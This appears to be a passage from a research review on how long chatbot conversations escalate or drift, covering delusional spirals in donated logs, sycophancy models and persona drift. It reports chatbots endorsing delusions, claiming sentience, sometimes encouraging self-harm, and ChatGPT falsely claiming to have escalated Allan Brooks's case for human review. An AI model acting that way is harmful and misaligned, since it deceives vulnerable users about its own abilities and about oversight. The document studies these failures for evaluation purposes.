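*The Chilling* (Wang, Umashankar and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on journalists on Twitter, found that replies did grow more toxic deeper into conversations. The replies also moved further from the journalist's original post, and about a third of the attackers and supporters began to attack each other. Targeted attacks may therefore develop differently from ordinary threads. But comparing replies by depth again mixes conversations that ended early with those that continued, so some of the increase could be because more toxic conversations lasted longer.

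### Early signs of trouble

In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) studied whether people can predict which conversations will turn hostile, using Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. They collected conversations that began politely and ended in a personal attack by one of the first two speakers. They paired each of these with a conversation from the same talk page that stayed civil, so that a difference in subject would not explain the result. The dataset has 635 pairs, or 1,270 conversations, with an average of 4.6 comments per conversation.

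Conversations that later turned hostile were more likely to open with a direct question ("Why's there no mention of it?") or a sentence beginning with "you". Those that stayed civil more often opened with a greeting, thanks or a hedge such as "I don't think". When the editor who later made the attack had started the conversation, the other editor's first reply also used "you" more often than first replies in the civil conversations did, which may mean the two were already pushing back at each other.

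A statistical model using such features, given only the first comment and reply, picked the conversation that would turn hostile in 61.6% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. People picked correctly in 72% of a sample of 100 pairs. The signs are real but weak, and they don't show that blunt wording causes the attack, because someone who is already angry may write bluntly and attack later.

Conversations can also recover. Zhang and colleagues saw some tense exchanges stay civil because one person kept calm or made amends. Later programs update their forecast after each comment, and *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of how well they revise it. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) say in *Wait! There's a Way Out* that existing programs still raise too many false alarms because they decide when to warn as if the rest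 of the conversation were already fixed. These researchers cut false alarms substantially, with no loss of accuracy, by separating the decision to warn from the estimate of risk.

### From a public thread to a private chat

Much of this research depends on conditions that a chat with one model lacks. New people can join a public thread at any time, take sides and perform for an audience, and moderators can delete comments or lock the discussion. A private chat has the same two parties throughout and no audience. It also has no close equivalent to political disagreement among dozens of commenters or to a sudden rush of activity. Developers usually train their models to stay polite when a user insults them, which should weaken the cycle of retaliation.

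Two findings by Saveski and colleagues hint that private exchanges might be calmer. Among large Twitter conversations of similar size, those where people replied back and forth were less toxic than those where everyone replied to the original tweet. Toxic replies were also more likely between people with no social connection. A user and a chatbot reply back and forth, but it is unclear whether a familiar chatbot counts as a social connection. The Twitter conversations were also all public and between people.

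The existing forecasting programs may not work well in other settings either. *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025) predicts trouble by generating possible continuations of a conversation, but its tests cover only Wikipedia and one Reddit debating community, because few suitable datasets exist. A chatbot test could still use the early signs from Wikipedia to script a simulated user. The user might open with a blunt question or an accusation using "you" and become abusive only later. In other runs, the user should calm down after a good reply.

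These statistical lessons all apply to language models. If alarming replies are more common in long chats than in short ones, the reason may be that people with certain problems write for longer. A tester can check by comparing early and late replies within the same chats, or by running a controlled test that varies only the length and keeps the content fixed. The failure rate per reply also differs from the share of conversations with any failure. A model that fails in 1% of its replies, with no drift at all, will fail at least once in about 26% of conversations with 30 replies.

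The largest gap in these studies is that a toxicity score can stay flat while emotions intensify and beliefs become more extreme, which are also forms of escalation. The bookkeeper who began with unpaid invoices and ended by asking whether the model missed her was never rude, and neither was the model, so Perspective would probably give all 60 turns low scores.

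## What long conversations with chatbots look like in real logs

Most recorded conversations with chatbots are very short. In WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections that researchers often use, the median conversation has two turns, meaning one user message and one reply. According to *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), such conversations make up over 60% of WildChat and over 67% of LMSYS-Chat-1M. A 60-turn conversation like the bookkeeper's would be very unusual in either collection.

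Jin and colleagues built their own collection, which has a median of eight turns. Part of the difference probably comes from how they gathered it. They recruited 1,058 people through a research platform and asked each to do two tasks of their choice, with up to ten minutes per task. Having set aside that time gave participants a reason to send more messages.

The researchers also labelled how each user message related to the earlier ones. Of the messages after the opening one, about three-quarters extended the current task and one in six made a completely new request. This resembles the step-by-step movement of human conversation more than a list of unrelated questions, though the labels are based on tasks, not topics.

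Long conversations can make up a small share of all conversations but a large share of all messages. If 95 of 100 conversations have two messages each and the other five have 60 each, the long ones contain 300 of the 490 messages. A tester who samples messages at random will then draw from a long conversation 61% of the time, compared with 5% when sampling conversations.

### Whose conversations the public logs contain

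WildChat is prone to selection bias, in which the way data is gathered makes some cases more likely to appear than others. Its creators offered free access to OpenAI's GPT models through Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers, to people who agreed to share their chats. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Among the least active users, programming accounted for 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, while creative writing accounted for 21.6% and 3.5%. Overall, WildChat's conversations were more like those of Copilot's heaviest users than those of its occasional users.

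WildChat also contains many near-identical prompts that probably came from software. They became so common that Hicke and Tomlinson left everything from September 2024 onwards out of their main analysis. Such prompts may lower the median length. In Copilot, the number of user messages per conversation grew by about half in six months, so old logs may understate how long people talk to chatbots today.

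Public logs may also contain too few intimate conversations, because someone in distress has good reason to avoid a service that publishes its chats. Nobody can tell from the logs how many are missing.

### Habits that settle early

Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users changed little over six months. Users as a group came to write more complex messages and take on more complex tasks, mainly because newcomers arrived with different habits. The changes in the group were about three times as large as those within one person's history, and the differences between occasional and heavy users were about ten times as large.

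*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) tracks 7,955 WildChat users across about 140,000 conversations, using only the opening message of each. It analyzes what people asked for separately from how they phrased it. Long-term users kept making new kinds of request, about two for every three conversations, but their phrasing settled into two to four forms within about five conversations.

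The two studies use categories of different sizes, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether people's requests change. Hicke and Tomlinson sorted conversations into nine purposes and 30 subject areas. Someone who asks for a different program every day stays in the same category under their scheme, but makes many new requests by the other study's measure.

Early phrasing also predicted later phrasing. People who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. The link held when Zhu and colleagues gave each user a separate base rate in their statistical model. They describe it as priming by early experience, but people who write "please" early may simply be polite, and the researchers acknowledge that their data cannot establish a cause.

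A simulated user who appears in several test conversations should therefore write in roughly the same way in each. These studies compare whole conversations or opening messages, so they can't show how a person's subject or mood changes between turn 1 and turn 60.

### Nineteen people who reported harm

Much longer conversations appear in logs donated by users who reported psychological harm. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of 19 such users, some of whom had answered a public call for volunteers, in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Mehta and colleagues used the same group to model mutual influence.

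The 19 logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Two of the logs hold nearly half of the messages. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the mean was about 82 and the longest had 5,067. Most replies came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

The researchers read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes, each for something a user or chatbot might do in a message. A Google model then scored every message against the codes for its sender. The shares below are averages across participants, so the heaviest users count no more than the others.

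| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Chatbot messages with any sign of sycophancy | more than 70% |
| Chatbot messages that gave the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5% |
| Chatbot messages that endorsed a delusion | 29.4% |
| Chatbot messages that claimed or implied sentience | 21.2% |
| User messages that endorsed a delusion | 15.5% |

More than 45% of all messages, counting both users' and chatbots', showed some sign of delusional content, a broad category that includes talk of "awakening" and chatbots' claims to abilities they lacked. The sycophancy category, which the paper's introduction puts above 80%, is also broad. It includes restating the user's point, which a chatbot may also do in a harmless conversation. Moore and colleagues had no logs from unharmed users for comparison.

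The Google model also applied the codes too often. In a check of 280 random messages, it found the behaviour it was checking for 49 times, while a majority of human raters found it 25 times. The raters confirmed only 4 of its 13 labels for grand significance. Its labels for claims of sentience were much more reliable, so the 21.2% figure is sounder than the 37.5%.

#### From ordinary tasks to shared fantasies

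Many of these users began with something ordinary. One asked for career advice, began using the chatbot to work through spiritual and romantic questions, and eventually planned a wedding with a character it was playing. Another was writing a screenplay and fell in love with a recurring character. A third discussed physics, became convinced they had found a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies.

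Nine of the 19 logs involved pseudoscientific theories, and nine involved AI sentience. Moore and colleagues noticed two broad patterns. Some users became partners with the chatbot in imagined discoveries, while others treated it as a lover. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

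Some of these paths ran across many conversations. One user asked for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into new chats and kept revising it. These new chats did not start from a neutral point, so a test that treats every conversation as independent would miss part of the path.

The researchers also confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. One participant died by suicide. When users expressed these thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

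#### Affection and the length of a conversation

Messages of romantic interest, from either party, tended to come before much longer stretches of conversation. For each code, Moore and colleagues fitted the equation

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the code, 0 if not) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

The ratio exp(β₁) compares how long conversations continue after messages with the code and after messages without it, at the same relative position in a conversation. The ratio was above 2 for romantic interest. Conversations also tended to continue longer after messages in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

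The equation can't establish that affection keeps people talking. The number of messages remaining equals the total length multiplied by the fraction still to come, so once the equation accounts for position, it mostly compares the total lengths of conversations. For example, halfway through a 200-message conversation, 100 messages remain regardless of what the middle message contains.

Affection could predict longer conversations without causing them. If nobody expressed affection before message 50, for example, every affectionate message would be in a conversation of at least 50 messages, even if affection had no effect on when people stopped. Loneliness could also make people both affectionate and inclined to write for longer. Because the equation has no separate baseline for each user, a few people who were both romantic and talkative could produce much of the pattern.

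#### Why the shares are not rates for all users

The sample also cannot be used to estimate how common such conversations are. The participants came forward because they felt harmed, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, which is why all 19 logs contain delusional content. The logs record what happened in these conversations, such as how often the chatbot claimed sentience, but not how many users who hear such a claim are later harmed. Estimating that would require a sample drawn from all users who heard the claim, including those who were not harmed.

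#### What newer models do with the same conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the same team, tested newer models on excerpts from 18 of these users' logs. It used a replay, a test that feeds a model messages from a recorded conversation. At each point, the model wrote the next reply, which was then replaced with the original reply before the test moved on. Every model showed less delusional, sycophantic and relationship-building behaviour than the original chatbots, but all still showed some.

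Part of that improvement comes from the choice of excerpts. The researchers picked passages where the original chatbot had behaved badly, so even the same model may do better on a second attempt. The original replies showed delusional behaviour in 86.2% of cases. GPT-4o, which had written most of them, showed it in 50.3% when the researchers ran it again. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, showed it in 15.6%, which is still a large improvement on the fairer baseline of 50.3%.

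Some results were worse with more conversation history. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the input, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

### Allan Brooks's million words

In May 2025 Allan Brooks spent nearly a month in conversation with ChatGPT, producing transcripts of more than a million words. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed them with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT led Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him, and how it urged him to contact government agencies.

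Brooks eventually realised that none of this was true and told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about it. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for review. When he questioned this, it claimed to have raised an alert manually, and a few hours later it said the case was awaiting human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no such ability. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which first sent him instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him.

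By then Brooks had stopped believing in his discoveries and was asking sceptical questions, yet the chatbot kept making false claims on a new subject. A test that ends when the simulated user gives up the false belief would miss this kind of failure.

### How agreement can turn a doubt into a conviction

Readers of Brooks's story, and of many others in the press, may conclude that flattery overwhelms people who are gullible or unwell. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to ask whether it could also overwhelm someone who reasons perfectly. Their imagined user follows Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a belief.

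The bookkeeper can stand in for that user. Suppose she is evenly split on whether her colleagues have agreed to shut her out, and that in fact they haven't. Each round has four steps:

1. She states a view. If she thinks a plot is 50% likely, she says there is one half the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts about her day. Since there is no plot, each has a 60% chance of pointing away from one (someone saved her a seat) and a 40% chance of pointing towards one (nobody asked her to lunch).
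3. The chatbot chooses what to tell her. An impartial reply passes on one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim best supports the view she has just stated, whether or not it is true.
4. She updates her belief as if the reply were impartial, and the next round begins.

If there were a plot, the 60% and 40% would be reversed. Each claim that points to a plot therefore multiplies her odds of a plot by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. One such claim raises her belief from 50% to 60%, and a second raises it to 69%. Her belief passes 99%, the level that Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral, when claims for a plot outnumber claims against it by 12.

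The feedback comes through the first step. When she is 69% confident in the suspicion, she voices it more often, so sycophantic replies support it more often. Once she is nearly certain, impartial replies still point towards the truth 60% of the time. By a simple calculation from these numbers, impartial replies outweigh sycophantic ones on average only if fewer than one reply in six is sycophantic.

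The chatbot in this model is not trying to deceive her. If she had happened to express trust in her colleagues during the first few rounds, the same process could have convinced her of the truth.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot and significantly more common when just 10% of replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half the simulated users ended up certain of something false. A chatbot that made random false claims caused fewer spirals, so inaccuracy alone does not explain the harm from sycophancy.

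#### Two remedies that help only partly

The simulated user goes wrong because it falsely assumes that the replies are a fair sample of the facts. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made spirals less common but didn't eliminate them, because a truthful chatbot can still choose which fact to mention. At least one of the two facts will point to a plot in 64% of rounds (1 − 0.6²), so the chatbot can mention such a fact that often. If it chose impartially, it would do so only 40% of the time.

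The other remedy is to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may flatter her and works out how much from its replies. Her risk was much lower, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, it was still higher than with an impartial chatbot. Above that range, the flattery became easier to spot. Combining the remedies did not remove the risk either, partly because true statements chosen to flatter are harder to recognise as flattery than invented ones.

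The paper's title makes the danger to a well-informed reasoner sound larger than it is. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts at even odds and has a correct model of the source can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. As Chandra and colleagues stress, a risk of that size could still affect many people when a billion use chatbots. But a risk this small is a weak explanation for what happened to Brooks, who came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him and carried on for a time anyway.

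#### Where the model departs from real conversations

The even starting odds matter a great deal, because few people begin by thinking it 50% likely that they have found a new branch of mathematics. Someone who gave the idea a 1% chance would voice it in about one round in a hundred, and a sycophantic chatbot would agree in the other 99 that it was false. Chandra and colleagues report that spirals are less common when the user starts with a stronger belief in the truth, but that the pattern remains. The model is better at explaining how a real doubt can harden than how an outlandish idea arises.

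The simulated user also has no source of information besides the chatbot, so she can't ask a colleague or notice that she was invited to lunch on Tuesday. She treats each reply as new evidence, although a real chatbot may be rephrasing what it said ten turns earlier.

The chatbot in the model has no memory of its own replies, so if the user changes her mind, a sycophantic reply immediately supports the new view. In the donated logs, by contrast, the chatbot's earlier messages strongly influenced its later ones, an effect that a mechanism based only on agreement with the user leaves out. Mehta and colleagues found that once this influence was high, it tended to stay high, with a detectable correlation across 17 of the chatbot's messages. They argue that evaluations should test both whether a chatbot avoids harmful replies and whether it can recover after giving one.

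The simulations show that agreement alone can produce a spiral under the stated conditions, but they can't establish how much agreement contributed to what happened to the 19 users.

### The same spiral with a friend

People talked each other into false or harmful beliefs long before chatbots existed. Chandra and colleagues point to subordinates who tell powerful people only what they want to hear, and to *co-rumination*, in which two adolescent friends keep confirming each other's negative thoughts and become more anxious and depressed. Psychiatrists have long described *folie à deux*, a delusion that one person passes to another and both then sustain. The gradual shift from a screenplay to a love affair with its character also resembles the stepwise transitions in telephone calls.

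A friend, however, eventually gets tired. In the bookkeeper's telephone call, the conversation moved from her overwork to the friend's holiday because the friend wanted to talk about it. Calls between people also have recognisable stopping points, which either caller can use. A chatbot doesn't get tired and has no news of its own, so the user usually has to change the subject or end the conversation. None of these studies counted how often chatbots change the subject, but in the logs of Moore and colleagues, chatbots sometimes encouraged users to stay on it. For example, one responded to a user's thoughts on AI sentience by asking whether to explore the idea more deeply.

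Friends also disagree, and a person usually has more than one. A simulated user who hears only from the chatbot is therefore unlike most people, but heavy use might make real users more like her. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that participants became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions over the course of the study. Given a choice, most picked a sycophantic chatbot over a more balanced one because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, rather than because the advice was better. If the bookkeeper makes the same choice, she may less often call her friend, the one person likely to ask why she thinks there is a plot.

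## Which conversations move a model away from its usual behaviour

The donated logs contain many replies that chatbots do not normally give. But the users chose their own subjects and kept returning to them, so the logs can't show which subjects move a model most. Experiments can, because researchers can vary what a simulated user talks about and keep the rest the same. To measure how far a reply is from the model's usual behaviour, researchers have used the model's internal activity, the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and the wording of its replies.

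### Finding the default character inside a model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations, and a trait or topic often corresponds to a particular direction among them. Lu and colleagues looked for the direction that corresponds to being the usual assistant. They worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and followed the same steps for each:

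1. They listed 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, with five system prompts for each.
2. The model answered 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 replies per character. It also answered the same questions as itself.
3. A second language model judged whether each reply really played the character, and the researchers dropped replies that did not.
4. They averaged the activations over each character's remaining replies.
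5. They subtracted the average for all the characters from the average for the model as itself. The result is the *Assistant Axis*.

A reply's position is the dot product of its activations with this axis. A high value means the model is close to its default character, and a low value means it is closer to the other characters.

The researchers also searched for the direction along which the characters differed most, without using the default replies. This direction largely matched the axis, with evaluators and consultants at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. Moving a model along the axis changed what it wrote. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally said it was Qwen. It introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience, when the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end.

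### Four subjects, three models, three simulated users

Lu and colleagues then tracked this position through simulated conversations on four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems, and the philosophy of AI. They wrote five user profiles for each subject and had a model generate 20 topics per profile, which made 100 conversations per subject. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played the user in all of these, so each of the three target models had 1,200 conversations.

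The conversations ran for up to 15 turns. Lu and colleagues seem to count a message and its reply as one turn, since they report 15,000 user messages, more than 12 per conversation. The maximum would be 30 turns if each message counted as one.

The models stayed near their default in coding and writing but drifted from it in the other two subjects. The pattern held for all nine pairings of target model and simulated user, so one simulator's habits are unlikely to have caused it, though people might behave differently from all three simulators.

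The researchers also grouped individual messages by content to see which groups came before the lowest positions. These included messages that pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, asked it to describe what its existence felt like, disclosed distress, or requested writing in a particular voice. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical advice kept the model near its default. A conversation's subject is therefore only a rough guide. The bookkeeper's question about a formula and her question about whether the model notices when she is gone would probably have opposite effects, even though they are in the same chat.

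The user's manner can also matter. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* applies a similar method to Gemma 2 27B in 2,940 simulated conversations, with users who were, for example, ironic or diplomatic. The model took on the user's style without being told to. A tester who gives every simulated user the same polite voice would miss this.

Lu and colleagues studied three models, none of which was a frontier model, and all three answered without a reasoning step. Their method requires access to activations, which developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders.

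### What the latest message predicts

Lu and colleagues ran a regression on the embeddings of the messages and found that the latest user message predicts a reply's position well but the change since the previous reply poorly. R², the share of variance explained, was 0.53 to 0.77 for the position and 0.10 for the change.

A model with no memory could produce both of the reported figures, so the low one is not necessarily evidence of some other force behind the changes. A change between two replies depends on two messages, and the regression included only the second. Suppose a model's position depends only on the latest message and some random noise, with an R² of 0.65. If the effects of consecutive messages have a correlation of 0.55, the latest message will explain about 10% of the change, by a rough calculation.

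A model with memory could also produce this result, because a message carries information about the conversation before it. For example, "I still can't stop thinking about what I told you" is unlikely to open a conversation. The regression also pooled four subjects with different average positions, so part of its success may come from distinguishing therapy-like conversations from coding ones. To separate these effects, a tester has to send the same message after different prefixes, a comparison covered later.

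One of the researchers' case studies, a single conversation, suggests that earlier messages also matter. The first message told Qwen to play an information broker who arranged insider trading, and the model's position fell far below normal. Questions about the broker's background lowered it further, while requests for explanations raised it. After several explanations it was back in the normal range, and Qwen then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the attempts, although it had complied with the earlier harmful requests. If only the latest message mattered, the first ordinary question should have been enough to bring the model back.

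### From an unusual character to a harmful reply

A reply can be far from the default and still be harmless. To see how often distance leads to harm, Lu and colleagues created 2,750 openings by pairing each of the 275 characters with ten innocent questions. They followed each opening with 440 harmful requests, such as one for ransomware strategies. The further the first reply was from the default, the more often the model complied (correlations between 0.39 and 0.52). Models near the assistant end very rarely complied. Further away, how harmful the answers were depended heavily on the character. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the default, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

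*Activation capping* keeps a model from moving too far along the axis while it writes. Lu and colleagues set a floor τ, based on typical positions, and corrected the activations *h* in several layers with the rule

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1. If the floor is 5 and the position is 3, the rule adds 2. If the position is 6, it changes nothing. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful replies to prompts that assign a harmful character by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of ability. It also changed the course of a conversation in which a simulated user withdrew from everyone else. The original Qwen had promised to be with the user forever, while the capped model gently suggested contact with other people.

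### Rival explanations of drift

The regression doesn't show how a model's behaviour changes as a conversation gets longer. Researchers have proposed three possibilities, each of which would need a different test: the influence of instructions fades, drift settles at a stable level, or the model switches suddenly at a tipping point.

#### Instructions that fade

Li and colleagues (2024) studied drift from characters assigned in a system prompt. They used self-play, in which two copies of the same model talk to each other (see the next section). *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* reports that they found significant drift within eight rounds for LLaMA-2-70B, a model from 2023. Li and colleagues attributed the drift to "attention decay". When a model produces a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so a system prompt shares that total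 with more text as the conversation grows. If all tokens had equal weight, a 200-token prompt would have two-thirds of the total after one 100-token message, and about 3% after 60 such messages. Real models don't spread attention evenly, but the example shows why length alone might weaken an instruction.

Fading also appears in newer models. Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Personas*, gave characters to seven models and found that the replies increasingly resembled those of the same models without a character. The characters faded more when the user was pursuing a task than when the user was interviewing the character, a difference that length alone does not explain.

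These models drifted towards the default assistant, whereas models in the therapy-like conversations of Lu and colleagues drifted away from it. Both results make sense if practical requests move a model towards the assistant and emotional or philosophical ones move it away.

#### Drift that settles

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More*, argue that drift does not keep growing. They compare a target model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, that receives the same conversation and a statement of the original goal. At turn *t*, the target model gives each possible next token *y* a probability qₜ(y), and the reference gives it pₜ(y). The distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

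Dₜ = Σ qₜ(y) log [qₜ(y) / pₜ(y)]

The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. Suppose only two continuations are possible, one formal and one chatty. If the reference model gives them 90% and 10% and the target model gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31 with natural logarithms.

Dongre and colleagues describe how the divergence changes with a recurrence, an equation that gives each value from the one before:

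Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + gₜ(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here *g* is the systematic tendency to drift, η is random variation, and δ is the effect of a correction, such as a reminder of the goal. If *g* is positive when divergence is low and negative when it is high, the divergence will hover around an equilibrium. To estimate the equilibrium, the researchers fitted a straight line, a + bDₜ, to the observed changes and found where it crosses zero, at −a/b. For example, if a = 4 and b = −0.2, the equilibrium is 20. The expected change is then −2 at a divergence of 30 and +2 at a divergence of 10.

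In one experiment, three models had to write exactly three formal bullet points in each of eight rounds while the user kept asking for a more conversational style. In another, models played customers of a shop or an airline and had to keep to the customer's goal. Divergence fluctuated but did not keep rising. Reminders lowered it, and in one case they reduced the estimated equilibrium for LLaMA-3.1-8B from 20.4 to 17.6.

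Eight rounds are too few to show what happens in a conversation of 60 turns. The negative slope is also weaker evidence than it seems. Short, noisy series tend to produce one even when nothing returns the values to a baseline, because an unusually high value is likely to be followed by a lower one by chance. The divergence also doesn't measure drift that both models share, since the reference model is given the same conversation. If the bookkeeper's flattery affected GPT-4.1 as much as the target model, the divergence would stay flat.

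#### A tipping point

*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) proposes that a model can produce good content for some time and then switch abruptly to bad content. In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), Johnson and Huo derived an earlier formula for a single attention head, the part of a model that calculates attention weights.

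The newer version represents good content by a vector **B**, bad content by a vector **D**, and each item already in the conversation by a vector **P**ᵢ. A larger dot product between an item and **B** means that the item favours good content more strongly. The model switches after *n*\* good items, where

n\* = Σ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) exp(Pᵢ·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B/T)]

rounded up to a whole number, and *T* is a constant that depends on the model's design. The top line is the head start that the conversation so far gives to good content. The bottom line is the push towards bad content that each additional good item adds. If the head start is negative, the model produces bad content at once. The push exists only when B·D is greater than B·B. Otherwise good content reinforces itself, and the model can stay with it.

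Johnson and Huo illustrate the formula with two-dimensional vectors, where **B** is (0.8, 0), **D** is (0.9, 0.5) and a neutral message is (0.4, −0.3). With *T* set to 1, two neutral messages give a head start of 0.303 against a push of 0.152, so the switch comes after two good items. Adding two messages at (0.2, 0.2), which lean towards the bad content, reduces the head start to 0.021, and the switch comes after one good item. Placing them at (−0.2, −0.2) instead raises the head start to 0.507, and the switch comes after four. These items are words or sentences of output, so *n*\* does not count turns.

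The researchers tested the formula on six models with 124 to 410 million parameters, tiny compared with current chatbots. After they excluded two cases close to the boundary, it correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed in 15 of 16 cases. It was right in 16 of the full 18, but always guessing "immediate" would have been right in 13. If each guess had a 13-in-18 chance of being right, 16 or more would be right about 9% of the time. Only five of the 18 cases were not immediate switches, so the test provides little evidence about the delayed switches that matter in a long conversation.

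The work appeared in the journal *Patterns* on October 8, according to Radio Santa Fe's *Crean una fórmula matemática que anticipa cuándo la inteligencia artificial puede volverse* (2026). The Russian newspaper Российская газета reports in *Созданная учеными формула ловит момент, когда ИИ начинает давать сомнительные ответы* (2026) that the formula matched 18 of 19 switches in seven models from three companies. That figure doesn't count false alarms, where the formula predicts a switch that never happens. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) reports good agreement between a related theory and models with up to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the 70 billion in the largest model that Lu and colleagues studied.

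#### Telling them apart

Two tests would help distinguish these explanations from each other and from the view that only the latest message matters. One is a long conversation with nothing provocative in it. The other is a single provocative message, such as a demand to know what the model feels, followed by ordinary requests.

| Explanation | Long, uneventful conversation | One provocative message, then ordinary requests |
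|---|---|---|
| Instructions fade | Drift keeps growing | Drift grows at much the same rate as without the message |
| Drift settles | Drift levels off | A jump, then a gradual return |
| Tipping point | No change, then possibly a sudden switch | A possible switch that can outlast the message |
| Latest message | No change | One unusual reply, then an immediate return |

Lu and colleagues plotted averages over up to 100 conversations, so their curves can't rule out sudden switches. If models switched suddenly but at different points in different conversations, the average would still slope gently, as if the usual behaviour were fading. Averaging would blur bursts of hostility in online threads in the same way. Testers therefore also need to look at single conversations.

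More than one explanation may be right. Qwen's gradual return from the role of information broker looks most like drift that settles, but the requests for explanations drove the return, as expected under the latest-message view.

### Drift in long coding sessions

*ContextEcho* is close to the first test but uses real work instead of an uneventful chat. It has 57 sessions from 29 donors. The main session contains 1,242 user messages and 9,643 steps by the programming assistant, such as reading a file or running a command.

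The researchers copied a session at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best, and then deleted the copy so that the question could not affect the original session or later measurements. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant's way of speaking. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session. In one case, a model disclaimed any preference after the filler and scored 3, but chose Python after the real session and scored 0.

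On the main session, 17 of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Models from the same company differed greatly. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1's was close to zero. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 reached 1.20, GPT-6 showed almost no drift, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between.

Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was already present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. Most measurements used a fixed-size window, which could have hidden the effect of growing length, but a rerun with the full history gave the same pattern. This pattern is hard to explain if instructions fade a little with every turn.

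The results also suggest that earlier messages affect a model's answers, since the answers differed between the two conditions even though the question was the same. But the kind of history mattered more than the particular history, because text from an unrelated session, or from the same session in shuffled order, had a similar effect.

Lu and colleagues found instead that coding kept models near their default, but they measured replies to coding requests, while *ContextEcho* interrupts the coding to ask the model about itself. A model may write ordinary code throughout and still answer a question about itself differently than it would in a fresh chat. The two measures may also capture different things, since steering a model along one such internal direction did not reproduce the *ContextEcho* scores.

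The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. For one target model, the main judge's scores gave an average gap of only 0.165 over all 57 sessions, and judges from five model families disagreed on whether the average was above or below zero. They agreed more closely on which models drifted more. Counts of hedging and expressive phrases, which don't depend on a judge, also showed a shift in the main session.

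Naming a favourite language is harmless in itself, but the real session also affected practical tasks. When asked for a single command with no introduction, the four Anthropic models in that test broke the format more often after the real session. Several models from other companies kept to the format but wrote much longer answers. But when the models continued the coding work, the real history made their next actions more accurate, probably because it contained the file names and error messages they needed.

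### What a reminder does

*ContextEcho* also tested the effect of inserting a short exchange of about 78 tokens before the question. The exchange described the model as an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, and included an example of a correctly formatted command. This raised the scores almost to the maximum for nearly all the models.

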